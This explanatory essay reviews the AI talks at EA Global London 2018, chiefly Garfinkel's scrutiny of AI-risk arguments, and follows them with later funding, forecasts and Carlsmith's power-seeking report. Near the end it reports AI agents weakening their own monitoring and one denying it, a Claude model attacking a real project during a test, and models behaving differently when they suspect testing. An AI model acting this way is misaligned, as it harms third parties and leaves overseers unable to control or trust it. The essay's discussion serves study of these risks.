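# The EA Global London 2018 talks on AI risk and AI governance

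## The conference, its recordings and the case for AI risk in 2018

EA Global: London 2018 was a conference of the effective altruism (EA) movement, held from 26 to 28 October 2018. Members of the movement use evidence and argument to look for the ways of doing the most good, and some donate money or choose their careers on that basis. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports the movement, organised the conference, filmed many of the talks and later published transcripts of some of them.

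Three of the talks related to artificial intelligence. Ben Garfinkel, in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, argued that the published arguments for prioritizing AI risk were not decisive. Jade Leung, in *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance* (2019), argued that private AI labs are better placed than governments to take the first steps in AI governance, meaning the norms, processes and institutions that steer those who build and use AI toward safe and beneficial outcomes. Brian Tse, in *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, proposed that the effective altruism movement work on preventing war between great powers, partly because such a war could push countries into developing advanced AI carelessly.

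### The event

EA Global is a series of conferences that CEA runs for people who already know the movement's ideas and who apply for a place. Applications for London had closed by 4 October 2018, when CEA gave the dates in the EA Newsletter, a monthly email it produced with the group Rethink Charity. In the 6 November newsletter, CEA reported more than 600 attendees and over 40 speakers, including CEA's own Larissa Hesketh-Rowe, Will MacAskill and Kerry Vaughan.

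The talks were only part of what people came for. Jamie Harris, who worked at the Sentience Institute, a group concerned largely with animals, described the weekend in *Event Review* (2018). Harris had arranged no meetings before the 2017 London conference but had twelve this time, some of them booked through a new CEA system for one-to-one conversations. Harris thought these conversations were often the most useful part of an EA event. There were also slightly fewer workshops than the year before and more meetups. The one-to-one conversations, workshops and meetups left no public record, so the recorded talks show only part of what 600 people discussed over the three days.

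How much of the programme AI should take up was already a matter of dispute. Joey Savoie, of the organisation Charity Entrepreneurship, had criticised CEA over how well it represented the movement's different causes, and CEA set out its thinking partly in response, as subscribers read in the EA Newsletter of 6 September 2018. The curator of EA Global answered Savoie with a count of talks by subject:

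| Subject of talk | EA Global 2018 | Four events of 2017 and 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, existential risk and global catastrophes | 25% | 20% |
| Animals | 21% | 15% |
| The movement itself, and rationality | 18% | 23% |
| Global health and development | 14% | 14% |
| Government and policy | 7% | 11% |
| Other | 14% | 19% |

"Existential risk" here means the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The count leaves out workshops, meetups and office hours, and it has no separate figure for AI. It covers the year's conferences as a whole and can include little, if anything, from London, because the curator was still asking readers to suggest London speakers in the same reply. Within those limits, AI and the other large-scale threats together had the biggest share in 2018, though only slightly more than animals.

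Some critics cared more about the choice of speakers than about the shares. One complained that the main animal-welfare speaker in 2016 studied parrot intelligence and seemed uninformed about animal welfare, even that of birds. The curator conceded that the choice of animal-welfare speakers in 2015 and 2016 "left a lot to be desired". For 2018, CEA had gathered an advisory board of about 25 outside experts in fields such as AI, biosecurity and global health. When readers asked who was on the board, the curator wanted to check with the members before naming them.

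### The sessions

CEA's transcripts of the Garfinkel and Tse talks give London as the venue. The introduction to Leung's talk doesn't mention a city, but the talk fits London and not the EA Global held in San Francisco earlier that year, because she opens with a scene set in 2018 and the first audience question refers to her previous EA Global talk as "just a few months ago". She gave that previous talk in San Francisco, on the part that private industry already plays in AI development, and the Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018) described it in August. Leung and Baum's workshop on governments and international bodies, *The Role of Existing Institutions in AI Strategy*, probably took place in San Francisco too, though its transcript gives only the year.

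Six other sessions belong to London, none of them mainly about AI:

- Joey Savoie, fresh from the argument over representation, explained how to found a high-impact charity.
- Rose Hadshar spoke on the long run of history, under the title "From the Neolithic Revolution to the far future".
- MacAskill, O'Keeffe-O'Donovan and Mogensen, in *Global Priorities Institute* (2018), introduced the aims and research of that institute, an Oxford centre that studies which problems matter most.
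- Mitch Riley spoke on A/B testing foreign aid, that is, trying two versions of a programme side by side to see which works better.
- Aaron Hamlin's subject, in "The plurality pandemic", was plurality voting, the system in which each voter picks one candidate and whoever gets the most votes wins.
- Max Dalton and a co-speaker, Jonas, discussed how to avoid doing harm by accident with a well-meant project.

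The evidence that the last two sessions, Hamlin's and Dalton's, took place at the London conference is their date on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. Both are dated 26 October 2018, the conference's opening day, as are the posts for Hadshar, Riley and the Global Priorities Institute. CEA cannot have posted them then, because the account that published them dates only from December 2018 and the institute's session took place on 27 October. CEA evidently gave the posts the date of the event.

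### From video to transcript

Most people who know these talks know them from the web, where they were slow to appear. CEA announced in the EA Newsletter of 11 February 2019, three and a half months after the event, that 21 London talks were on YouTube. In the 7 March newsletter, it said it was working to have them all transcribed, but it never did so for some. The posts for Hadshar's and Riley's talks and the MacAskill session still say that a transcript will come "in the future".

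The transcripts that did appear went up on CEA's own site, effectivealtruism.org, and on the EA Forum, where readers could reply. The Forum's new version had its full launch on 7 November 2018, ten days after the conference ended. On the Forum, Garfinkel's transcript is dated 9 February 2019, Savoie's 22 February, Tse's 11 March and Leung's 8 April. CEA edited the texts lightly for clarity.

Because of the delay, the context had changed slightly by the time people read the talks. In February 2019 the AI lab OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that set records on many writing tasks, but released only a weaker version to the public because it feared malicious use of the full one. Readers of Leung's case for company leadership that April therefore had a recent example of a lab making its own rules, which the London audience had lacked.

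Garfinkel's transcript also confused some readers. It first appeared on the Forum under the headline "How sure are we about this AI stuff?", which did not include his name, and was posted by an account called "Centre for Effective Altruism". One reader wrote that the headline had been confusing and that adding Garfinkel's name would make clear that this was not an official CEA statement. A second reader had a friend who had mistaken it for one and was "thoroughly surprised and confused". The account name made the "we" in the headline seem to mean CEA, which Garfinkel mentions as one of the organisations recommending careers in AI safety and governance, so it looked as if CEA had begun to doubt its own advice in public.

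CEA added Garfinkel's name to the headline, renamed the account "EA Global Transcripts" and said that it would review how it published talks and might post them under the speakers' own accounts. The post now appears under Garfinkel's account. On effectivealtruism.org, the talk kept the short headline, with Garfinkel's name in the introduction below it.

### The speakers

All three speakers had ties to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The institute included the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which worked on the political problems that advanced AI would bring. Leung was GovAI's Head of Research and Partnerships, according to the notice for her February 2019 Cambridge talk, *Who do we want to control human-level AI?*. Her own work dealt with private companies and with technologies that have both civilian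 and military uses. Her London subject came directly from GovAI's research programme, which included work on how firms developing AI were likely to deal with national governments and on China's AI strategy.

Tse was a policy affiliate of the institute. In a later EA Global talk he discussed cooperation between China and the West on AI, a narrower version of the great-power question he had raised in London. Garfinkel was a researcher at the institute. He told the London audience that he was not a technical researcher and that they should treat some of his criticisms with caution. In 2020 he invited questions on the Forum in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, listing among his topics the longtermist case for work on AI, surveillance and privacy, and the balance between attack and defence.

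Garfinkel later became director of GovAI, which left Oxford and set up as an independent organisation. Leung, who had wanted companies to lead, worked on governance at OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute. Tse founded Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and international cooperation. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024.

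### Why AI was on the programme

The speakers assume two ideas that were familiar to the audience. The first is cause prioritisation, which means deciding how much money and effort each problem, such as AI risk or global health, should get. People in the movement usually ask how much is at stake in a problem, how neglected it is, and how much extra work would help solve it. Tse's talk covers those questions in that order. The answers matter because people in the movement treat its resources as a portfolio, in which a larger share for one cause leaves less for the others.

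The second idea is longtermism, the view that effects on future generations are the most important consideration, or one of the most important, in choosing what to work on. If humanity survives for a long time, nearly everyone who will ever live is still to be born, so an action that improved all those lives even slightly could outweigh a large benefit to people alive now. Longtermists therefore consider a disaster from which the world never recovers far worse than one from which it recovers in fifty years. This reasoning allowed work on AI risk to compete with malaria programs for funding in 2018, even though AI had killed hardly anyone.

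The argument that AI might cause a permanent disaster rested on a small body of writing. Garfinkel named Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) as the main work. Bostrom argued that people might be unable to stop or correct a machine that exceeded human abilities in every area and had different goals from theirs. Before the book, the main source was a series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who had been warning about the danger online since the 2000s. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own design might surpass people very quickly, and that human values are too complex to write down as a simple goal. Garfinkel, who had doubts about this literature, worked at the institute that Bostrom ran.

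"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei and others, is a technical paper on accidents in machine learning, in which engineers train a system on data or feedback instead of programming each step. Its examples are everyday ones, such as a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nothing in its instructions gave the vase any value. Garfinkel recommended the paper as the clearest account of why it is hard to be confident that a system will behave as intended in all circumstances. The paper described the safety problem in terms AI researchers recognised, but the argument that such failures might grow into ones that end civilisation still depended mostly on Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

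By Garfinkel's account, the movement had so far talked about AI more than it had funded it. AI risk received only a small part of individual members' donations and about 5 percent of grants from the Open Philanthropy Project, the movement's largest grant-maker. Most members who answered surveys did not put AI first. He roughly estimated that fewer than a hundred people worldwide worked on AI safety or governance with the very long term in mind. But CEA and the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours were steering people toward the field, and Garfinkel thought that more people were changing careers for AI than for most other causes. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him in 2020, it wrote in its introduction that arguments about AI had prompted millions of dollars in donations and many career changes.

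According to the newsletter of 7 March 2019, sent less than a month after Garfinkel's transcript went online, the Open Philanthropy Project had made its largest grant to date. It gave $55 million to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a new think tank at Georgetown University focused on AI policy.

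## Does the importance of AI make it a good thing to work on?

Garfinkel began with what he called the intuitive argument for working on AI, or the "AI is a big deal" argument. It has three premises:

1. The future matters most, so an action that affects future generations is likely to be more pressing ethically than one that affects only the world today.
2. Technology is likely to make the world very different in the future, just as it has over the past thousand years.
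3. Among the technologies likely to bring especially large changes, AI stands out.

The conclusion is that working on AI is a very good way to influence the long-term future, so people should try to shape its development for the better.

Garfinkel largely accepted the premises. He thought machines that can do everything people do, perhaps much better, were at least physically possible, and he was confident that a world containing them would look very different from ours. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of the next few years, has since put the third premise more strongly, predicting that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. Garfinkel's objection applies even if that prediction is right, because a technology can transform the world without giving anyone much influence over the outcome.

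The argument leaves out what he called leverage, the ability to influence, in a foreseeably good or bad direction, a lasting outcome that could go either way. He thought long-term importance was perhaps necessary for leverage but certainly not enough. Electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel all changed the world, but he found it very hard to imagine what someone early in their development could have done to make a lasting and foreseeably good difference.

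### An Englishman in 1780

Garfinkel's main example was an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to go well, in a way that would still matter today. Garfinkel doubted that the man could have done much, but didn't explain why. His definition of leverage suggests some reasons. If the man had refused to build steam engines, someone else would have built them. If he had persuaded the mill owners in his town to treat their workers well, the owners' grandchildren could have stopped doing so. He also couldn't have foreseen some of the biggest effects, such as burning coal warming the climate, because scientists didn't show that carbon dioxide traps heat until the 1850s.

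An Englishman of the 1780s could have done lasting good by joining the campaign against the slave trade that started in London in 1787. But he wouldn't have found that opportunity by asking which technology was about to change the world most.

In his 2020 Q&A thread on the EA Forum, Garfinkel explained the lack of leverage more fully, using the example of the much earlier shift from hunting and gathering to farming. Human groups then had no authority above them and little ability to coerce each other or make credible promises. If farming gave one group an advantage, its neighbours had to adopt it or lose out. Farming therefore spread almost inevitably, even though some evidence suggests that people often preferred hunting and gathering. Norms and institutions also drift over time, especially in societies without writing, so a group that found a better way to organise a farming village had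 little chance of passing it down for thousands of years.

Garfinkel thought AI might escape both problems. If progress is sudden and happens mostly in one place, a single political community could become much more powerful than all the others, which would ease the pressure of competition. Values and institutions might also be more stable in a world that AI systems largely run. One questioner suggested that the comparison with earlier revolutions holds only to the extent that AI "takeoff" is slow. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the first system to do this became stronger than the rest of the world, anyone who had influenced its design would have had a huge effect on the future. Garfinkel agreed. The example of 1780 is therefore weaker evidence than it first seems, because its relevance to AI depends on a forecast of how fast takeoff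 will be.

### Replies from the audience and the Forum

An audience member in London objected that AI is a problem-solving machine and so differs in kind from a steam engine. Garfinkel replied with what he considered the strongest version of this objection, that people may hand more and more responsibility to machines until humans have almost no control left and can't take it back. He thought such a point of no return was fairly plausible over a very long time span, but he didn't expect one soon unless things went quite wrong or took a surprising course. If the handover took a thousand years, he said, he wasn't optimistic that people working today could do much to influence it.

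A commenter on the Forum transcript of Garfinkel's talk argued that AI differs greatly from the agricultural and industrial revolutions because there seems to be a serious chance that an AI accident will kill everyone, and neither revolution posed a comparable danger. The commenter added that people can lower that chance through safety research and by discouraging arms races. This is a good reply to the 1780 example, because extinction is permanent and would clearly be bad. Preventing it would count as leverage if the risk is real and work done now can reduce it. Whether the risk is real depends on the case for AI accidents, which Garfinkel treated separately.

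Another commenter argued that, while a wheel has to be round, many different kinds of AI system might become powerful, and switching costs or branding could keep an inferior kind in use. What people do now could therefore affect which kind the world ends up with. Even so, that choice might not last, and people might not be able to tell which choice is good. The leading labs have since mostly converged on large language models, so the broad design may have been less open than the commenter thought, though the labs still choose what behaviour to train into their models.

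### The case from instability

Garfinkel then looked at more specific reasons for working on AI, each of which tries to supply the missing leverage. One is the case from accidents. Another, which he called the case from instability, is that AI could raise the risk of permanently damaging conflict or collapse. Countries already compete for the economic and military benefits of AI, and he expected the competition to grow as the applications become more important. He listed several ways in which this could end badly:

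- Some countries may gain power at the expense of others, and many experts on international security think war is especially likely at such times.
- New weapons may make accidental escalation more likely or favour the attacker over the defender.
- Governments may misjudge a rival's actions, or their own new technology, while it is changing fast.
- Unemployment or inequality may weaken a country's institutions from within.
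- Terrorists and other small groups may become able to do much more harm.

He found many of these concerns plausible and thought they deserved far more research. By 2018 he gave them more weight than accidents, which had first drawn him to the subject. But he had two reservations. The first was that researchers had done so little work on these dangers that nobody knew how worried to be, and AI might turn out not to be destabilising at all. The second, which he admitted was "somewhat callous", was that a mid-sized war by historical standards might not affect the very long term, so a longtermist would need to show that AI could cause something much worse.

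His answers in 2020 made that bar look even higher. He said that killing virtually everyone seemed really hard, and that history suggested civilisations recover. Complex societies arose independently several times, and people eventually rebuilt after the Bronze Age collapse and the fall of Rome, though by his count it took a couple of thousand years. But those collapses were regional and didn't involve nuclear weapons, so they are limited evidence about a modern world war. Tse's London talk addressed how much damage such a war might do.

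One Forum commenter had the more practical worry that people had known about the instability problem for at least five years and seemed to have made no progress on it. Garfinkel's remark about the lack of research is a partial answer, since a problem that few people have studied may be easier than it looks.

### The case from lock-in

Lock-in means that a decision or outcome becomes permanent, or nearly so. Garfinkel gave the design of the US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War as examples of past decisions and events whose effects might last for centuries. Decisions about how to design or govern AI systems might last even longer, and if so, it would be worth making sure they are good.

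He thought this case was hard to make. There are very few examples of long-term lock-in, and even fewer in which people could have predicted what would be good. The most prominent are probably the major religions, which have carried some choices forward for thousands of years. His own two examples are much more recent, since the Constitution dates from 1787 and the war had ended only 73 years before he spoke. It is also hard to know what to lock in, because something that works well now might work badly once the rest of the world has changed. Overall, he felt that truly irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely to come soon, even if progress was quite rapid, though he said others might disagree.

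A Forum commenter asked why a superhuman AI would lock in a set of values any more than human brains already do. Garfinkel's 2020 answers suggest one reason is that humans die and their successors change their minds, which is partly why institutions drift. If people eventually have almost no part in running the world, and one group has had disproportionate influence over the AI systems that take over, that group's values could persist without this drift. The argument from lock-in therefore also depends on how soon this handover of control comes.

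### What he recommended

After these criticisms, Garfinkel said he was "actually fairly optimistic" about AI safety and governance as areas to work in. He knew of no cause that offered high assurance of a long-term effect, but AI at least had plausible routes to one, which put it "head and shoulders above most areas you might choose to work in". He also considered it extraordinarily neglected. He hesitated to recommend any substantive policy to governments beyond building up their expertise and talking more with the private sector, but he thought examining the case for working on AI could be especially valuable because it might shape the movement's spending for years.

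When an audience member asked whether other causes had more decisive arguments, he said that none did, but that it is easier to set a lower bound on the usefulness of work on nuclear war and pandemics. Nuclear war has almost happened before, and one in the next century is at least plausible. Scientists partly understand how it would affect the climate. He said it would also be hard to be more than 99 percent sure that humanity would recover. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear war this century is 10 percent. With at least a 1 percent chance of no recovery, the chance of permanent ruin is at least 1 in 1,000.

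Garfinkel found it difficult to give a confident minimum of that kind for AI. But a low minimum is compatible with a high best guess, and he thought AI was "probably or possibly" still the most promising area. In 2020 he put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century at between 0.1 and 1 percent. He knew this was low by the standards of people working on long-term AI risk, but considered it more than enough to justify a lot of work.

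### How the field has grown

Garfinkel asked in 2018 how large a part of the movement's portfolio AI would be in five or ten years. AI then made up about 5 percent of the grants made by the Open Philanthropy Project, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. Its total giving in 2025 was just over $1 billion, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so AI's share had reached roughly a third. For 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI alone. One grant of $160 million, for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, is larger than Coefficient Giving's whole 2025 budget for technical AI safety research.

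Funding for global health has not shrunk to make room for AI. In *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced the $3.5 billion on top of $1 billion for 2026. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that specialises in global health, and $2 billion of the new money is for malaria.

The number of people in the field has grown too. Garfinkel's rough estimate was under a hundred, and by September 2025 about 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations, some 600 of them on technical research. The comparison is inexact because he counted only those with the very long term in mind, and the later figure leaves out many academics. Even so, the field is probably around ten times as large as it was in 2018, so the claim that it is "extraordinarily neglected" is a weaker reason to join it than it was then. Coefficient Giving now describes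 staff time as the main limit on its own impact, and says there are more promising projects than people to work on them.

### How soon

The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Asked about this, Garfinkel replied that nobody could be confident about when advanced AI would arrive. He thought it would be hard to put the chance of major developments within thirty years below about 1 percent.

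Some forecast timelines are now far shorter. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

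Lifland and colleagues' biggest piece of evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4 percent.

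The group's dates have changed a good deal. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid 2028. The November change depends heavily on one estimate with a wide range, since METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. But people who expected AI early have predicted well so far. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, who used to expect progress to slow down, wrote in March that their predictions had been much more accurate than his own.

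If the November forecast is even roughly right, a thousand-year handover of control is no longer a natural assumption, and Garfinkel's expectation that no irreversible decision would come soon looks doubtful. But the early arrival of advanced AI doesn't guarantee that people working on it can influence the outcome. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and they warn that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher. A country that fears being overtaken this way has a strong reason to press ahead, much as early farmers' neighbours had little choice but to farm.

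## Were the arguments for a catastrophic AI accident sound?

Garfinkel spent more of his talk on accidents than on instability and lock-in together. The argument for a catastrophic accident starts from failures like the cleaning robot's in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". If AI becomes more powerful and people give it more responsibility, such failures should become more serious. The worst would be an existential accident, a safety failure so severe that it permanently derails civilisation.

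Garfinkel said that most writing about catastrophic AI accidents described roughly the same scenario. A single AI system improves enormously over a short period, until it is far more capable than any person or any other AI system. Researchers then give it a quite simple goal, and the system pursues that goal single-handedly in a way that goes against what they intended.

In the stock example, the owner of a paperclip factory finds a superintelligent AI on his doorstep, with a slot for a goal. He inserts "maximize paperclip production". The AI works out that the best way to do this is to take over all the world's resources and turn them into paperclips, and it is so capable that nobody can stop it.

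### Few texts and few critics

Garfinkel's first complaint was that so little had been written making the argument. Apart from Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, he could name only brief treatments by people such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the philosopher David Chalmers. These writers relied on abstract concepts like "optimization power" and on thought experiments, and he wasn't sure how much these count as evidence. Many AI researchers, perhaps most, found the argument implausible when they encountered a summary of it, and he thought people should take that seriously.

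He also said that most of the texts were older than the rise of deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies today's leading AI. This complaint is weaker than it sounds because, as Garfinkel himself noted in 2020, machine learning had largely overtaken older, hand-programmed AI by the time Bostrom's book came out.

He also complained that hardly any sceptical expert had written a point-by-point account of where the argument goes wrong. A reader on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, thought this was the most important point in the talk. "We have no good critics", the reader wrote in *Thoughts on Ben Garfinkel’s “How sure are we about this AI stuff?”*. Machine-learning researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun thought the arguments were too obviously misguided to be worth a detailed reply.

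One commenter there said a serious critic would need to know the arguments in *Superintelligence* thoroughly, really want to solve the problem if it exists, and be ready to answer counter-criticism. A sceptic replied that counter-criticism was hard to get. The first commenter then reread the sceptic's last essay and found a comment they had left under it, apologising for not having commented more. Another reader asked when a lack of good critics should count as evidence that a claim is true. The answer was that it depends on how many people have looked for flaws. If "2 + 2 = 4" were wrong, someone would have noticed, but a claim few people care about may have flaws that nobody has bothered to write up.

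Some criticism did exist. In 2020 the LessWrong writer Wei Dai objected that people on the site had noticed many problems with the classic arguments, and cited several of their own posts. Garfinkel agreed, and added that the economist Robin Hanson and the researcher Katja Grace had written good critiques more than a decade earlier. But these critiques were scattered. Garfinkel had given the London talk partly because there was so little online that he could send people to, and when a sceptical PhD student in the audience asked how to help, he said that even simple blog posts would be useful.

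### Sudden jumps

Garfinkel saw no clear reason to expect one system to leap ahead of all the others, and he recommended Grace and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on why progress might be gradual. A Forum commenter pointed out that the classic texts give a mechanism for such a leap, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI helps with AI research and so speeds up its own development. The LessWrong reader thought a takeover didn't need a jump, because an AI could improve gradually inside a closed test environment and already be superintelligent when it broke out.

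Garfinkel developed his objection in a 158-minute interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He called the sudden-jump picture "brain in a box" and contrasted it with smooth progress, in which many systems gradually become more general. One listener replied in an 80-minute video, *A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments*, and remarked that a podcast is less suited to close analysis than a written article.

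In the Forum discussion of the interview, a questioner suggested that a lead of a few months might be enough for one group to dominate. Garfinkel thought smooth progress made this harder to imagine, but he didn't know how smooth it would have to be. He also wouldn't count on rival AI systems to keep each other in check if most of them were badly misaligned, meaning that they had aims their designers didn't want. He compared this to endangered gorillas counting on warring human communities to balance each other out. He thought the main benefit of smooth progress was that people would see smaller accidents first and learn from them.

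AI now does a substantial share of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate, and people still supervised the work. The figure also measures how much of the work Claude led, not how fast the models improve. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues calculated is far from a system that overtakes the world in a few days, though the early part of such a process might look like this. Garfinkel has been right so far that progress comes without one enormous jump, but AI now does part of the AI research that was supposed to cause the jump.

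### Goals before capabilities, or after

In the paperclip story, the machine is already highly intelligent when its owner gives it a goal. Garfinkel pointed out that in machine learning, loosely speaking, engineers first choose a goal or a form of feedback, and the system becomes more capable as it trains.

The commenter who had brought up recursive self-improvement thought this was a misreading. An AI that improves itself must already be pursuing something, so the classic texts can't mean that the goal arrives last. The commenter took the stories about goal slots as illustrations of other points, such as the danger of a superintelligence with the wrong values, and not as predictions of how anyone will build one. The commenter also asked why the order mattered, since an accident is possible either way. Someone answered that an already capable system would be less likely to misunderstand its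 goal, but the commenter saw considerations on both sides. People could tell a very capable system to do what they mean, and it might work that out from imprecise instructions. But if they made a mistake, they would immediately have a misaligned superintelligence, whereas if the system got its goal early, there would be a period when they could still contain and test it.

That period of testing became central to Garfinkel's argument in 2020. He said that someone who trained a house-cleaning robot only to minimise dust would see that this was a bad idea long before the robot could take over the world, and probably before it could use a doorknob. Asked about Deep Blue, the chess computer, he accepted that goals and capabilities can be separated to some degree, since a minus sign in the right place might make it fairly good at losing at chess.

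Wei Dai gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a counterexample, because it seemed to acquire general ability first, with the choice of goal left for later. Wei Dai added that a tight link between goals and capabilities could make matters worse, because people might know exactly which goals they wanted and still be unable to build a capable system that had them. Garfinkel replied that GPT-3 did have a goal of sorts, to produce text that would be unsurprising to find on the internet, and that training it to write great novels would change its goal and its abilities together.

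Labs now normally build leading models the way Wei Dai's example described. They first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, which gives it broad knowledge and skill, and then train it to be a helpful assistant or to complete tasks. The later training also adds ability, as Garfinkel expected, but the sequence is closer to the factory owner's than it was in 2018.

### Knowing what people want

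Garfinkel responded to Yudkowsky's point about the complexity of human values by arguing that machine learning can already capture subtle things that nobody can specify. No programmer can state the rules for recognising a face or flying a helicopter, yet systems learn to do both from data. He saw no clear reason why human preferences would be different.

This led to a dispute on the Forum about what the danger was supposed to be. One commenter took the argument to be that programmers would try to convey human values and fail. That danger should shrink as AI gets better at learning complicated things. Another commenter said the argument concerned an AI with any non-human values, whether or not a misunderstanding had caused them. A third thought the paperclip story was plainly about a misunderstanding, since the owner also wanted the world to survive.

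Four years later, a commenter returned to the thread to report that Anthropic was using an AI's own understanding to improve its behaviour. In the company's Constitutional AI method, as the commenter described it, a chatbot writes a reply and rewrites it to be more ethical, and Anthropic then trains it to produce replies more like the second version. The method depends on the model already having a fair idea of what people consider ethical.

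But understanding what people want doesn't guarantee acting on it. In a July 2026 security test, with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off, a Claude model attacked a real software project outside the test. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) then replayed the scenario many times for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make attacks less frequent, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Garfinkel was right that machines could learn what people value, but the commenter who worried about non-human values better explained what could still go wrong.

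### Early warnings

Garfinkel argued in 2020 that an existential accident requires two failures. A training method that looks promising has to produce systems that would kill everyone, and people have to miss the problem until such a system exists. He doubted both. If a method tended to make systems deceptive, he expected people to see failed or harmless acts of deception first, because developers would train many systems over several years.

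Such signs have now appeared. Fortune (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. ABC News (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported two more, in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring of their work. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. Garfinkel's prediction was correct, but a warning sign helps only if the developer can find and fix its cause.

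He had also assumed that no sane person would use a system they knew to be dangerous. If people never found a better method than writing goals by hand, he could think of two main ways humanity might die out. A government might build a paperclip-style machine as a deterrent, like a nuclear arsenal, or a group that wanted to destroy the world might obtain one. He considered both unlikely. In 2021 he read a report that listed more ordinary reasons for using a misaligned system, such as large benefits, competition and misjudging the risk. That list changed his views more than anything else in the report.

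### Carlsmith's fuller argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) was the kind of detailed written case that Garfinkel, in London, had regretted not having. The report, by Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, concerns systems that make plans, understand how power over people would help those plans, and outperform the best humans at important tasks such as scientific research. Carlsmith divided the argument into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the estimated chance of catastrophe by 2070. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers, including Garfinkel and the philosopher David Thorstad, to make their own estimates, and Carlsmith published the results as *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

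| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems, at an affordable cost | 65% | 30% | 75% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but power-seeking ones | 40% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 50% | 30% |
| Humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 30% | 0.5% |
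| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 98% |
| **All six** | **5%** | **0.4%** | **0.00002%** |

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, put the total above 77 percent. By May 2022 Carlsmith's own estimate had risen to more than 10 percent. Garfinkel's 30 percent for the first premise looks very low compared with recent forecasts, but raising it to 100 percent would increase his total to only about 1.4 percent. The same change would increase Carlsmith's original estimate to about 8 percent. Most of the remaining gap between the two estimates comes from the third premise, on how hard it is to build a safe system.

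The third premise is based on the instrumental convergence thesis, that power is useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals will tend to seek it. The classic argument combined this with the orthogonality thesis, that a system of any intelligence could have almost any goal. In the 2020 discussion, Garfinkel accepted both theses as usually stated, but thought they were nowhere near enough to establish a high risk.

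He explained why in his answers to Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, using the example of a toy car that can start its engine or leave it off. Starting the engine makes a huge number of journeys possible, while leaving it off allows only one outcome, so starting it is the best move for nearly every goal the car could have. But if its trainers penalise starting the engine, the car soon learns not to, and giving it more speeds to choose from doesn't make this harder to learn. We therefore can't infer much about the behaviour a particular training process will produce from what is best for most possible goals.

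He also imagined a robot whose trainers punish anything close to violence but show it only one door marked as a fire exit. In a new building it might wrongly use other fire exits and still never hurt anyone. Its training would have failed without making it seek power.

Carlsmith found this example useful, and has since agreed that the treatment of instrumental convergence was among the weakest parts of the report. But he worried less about trainers rewarding visibly bad behaviour than about them rewarding good behaviour that has a bad motive, as when a system behaves well now to gain power later. The Security Institute's replays show how hard this can be to rule out. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

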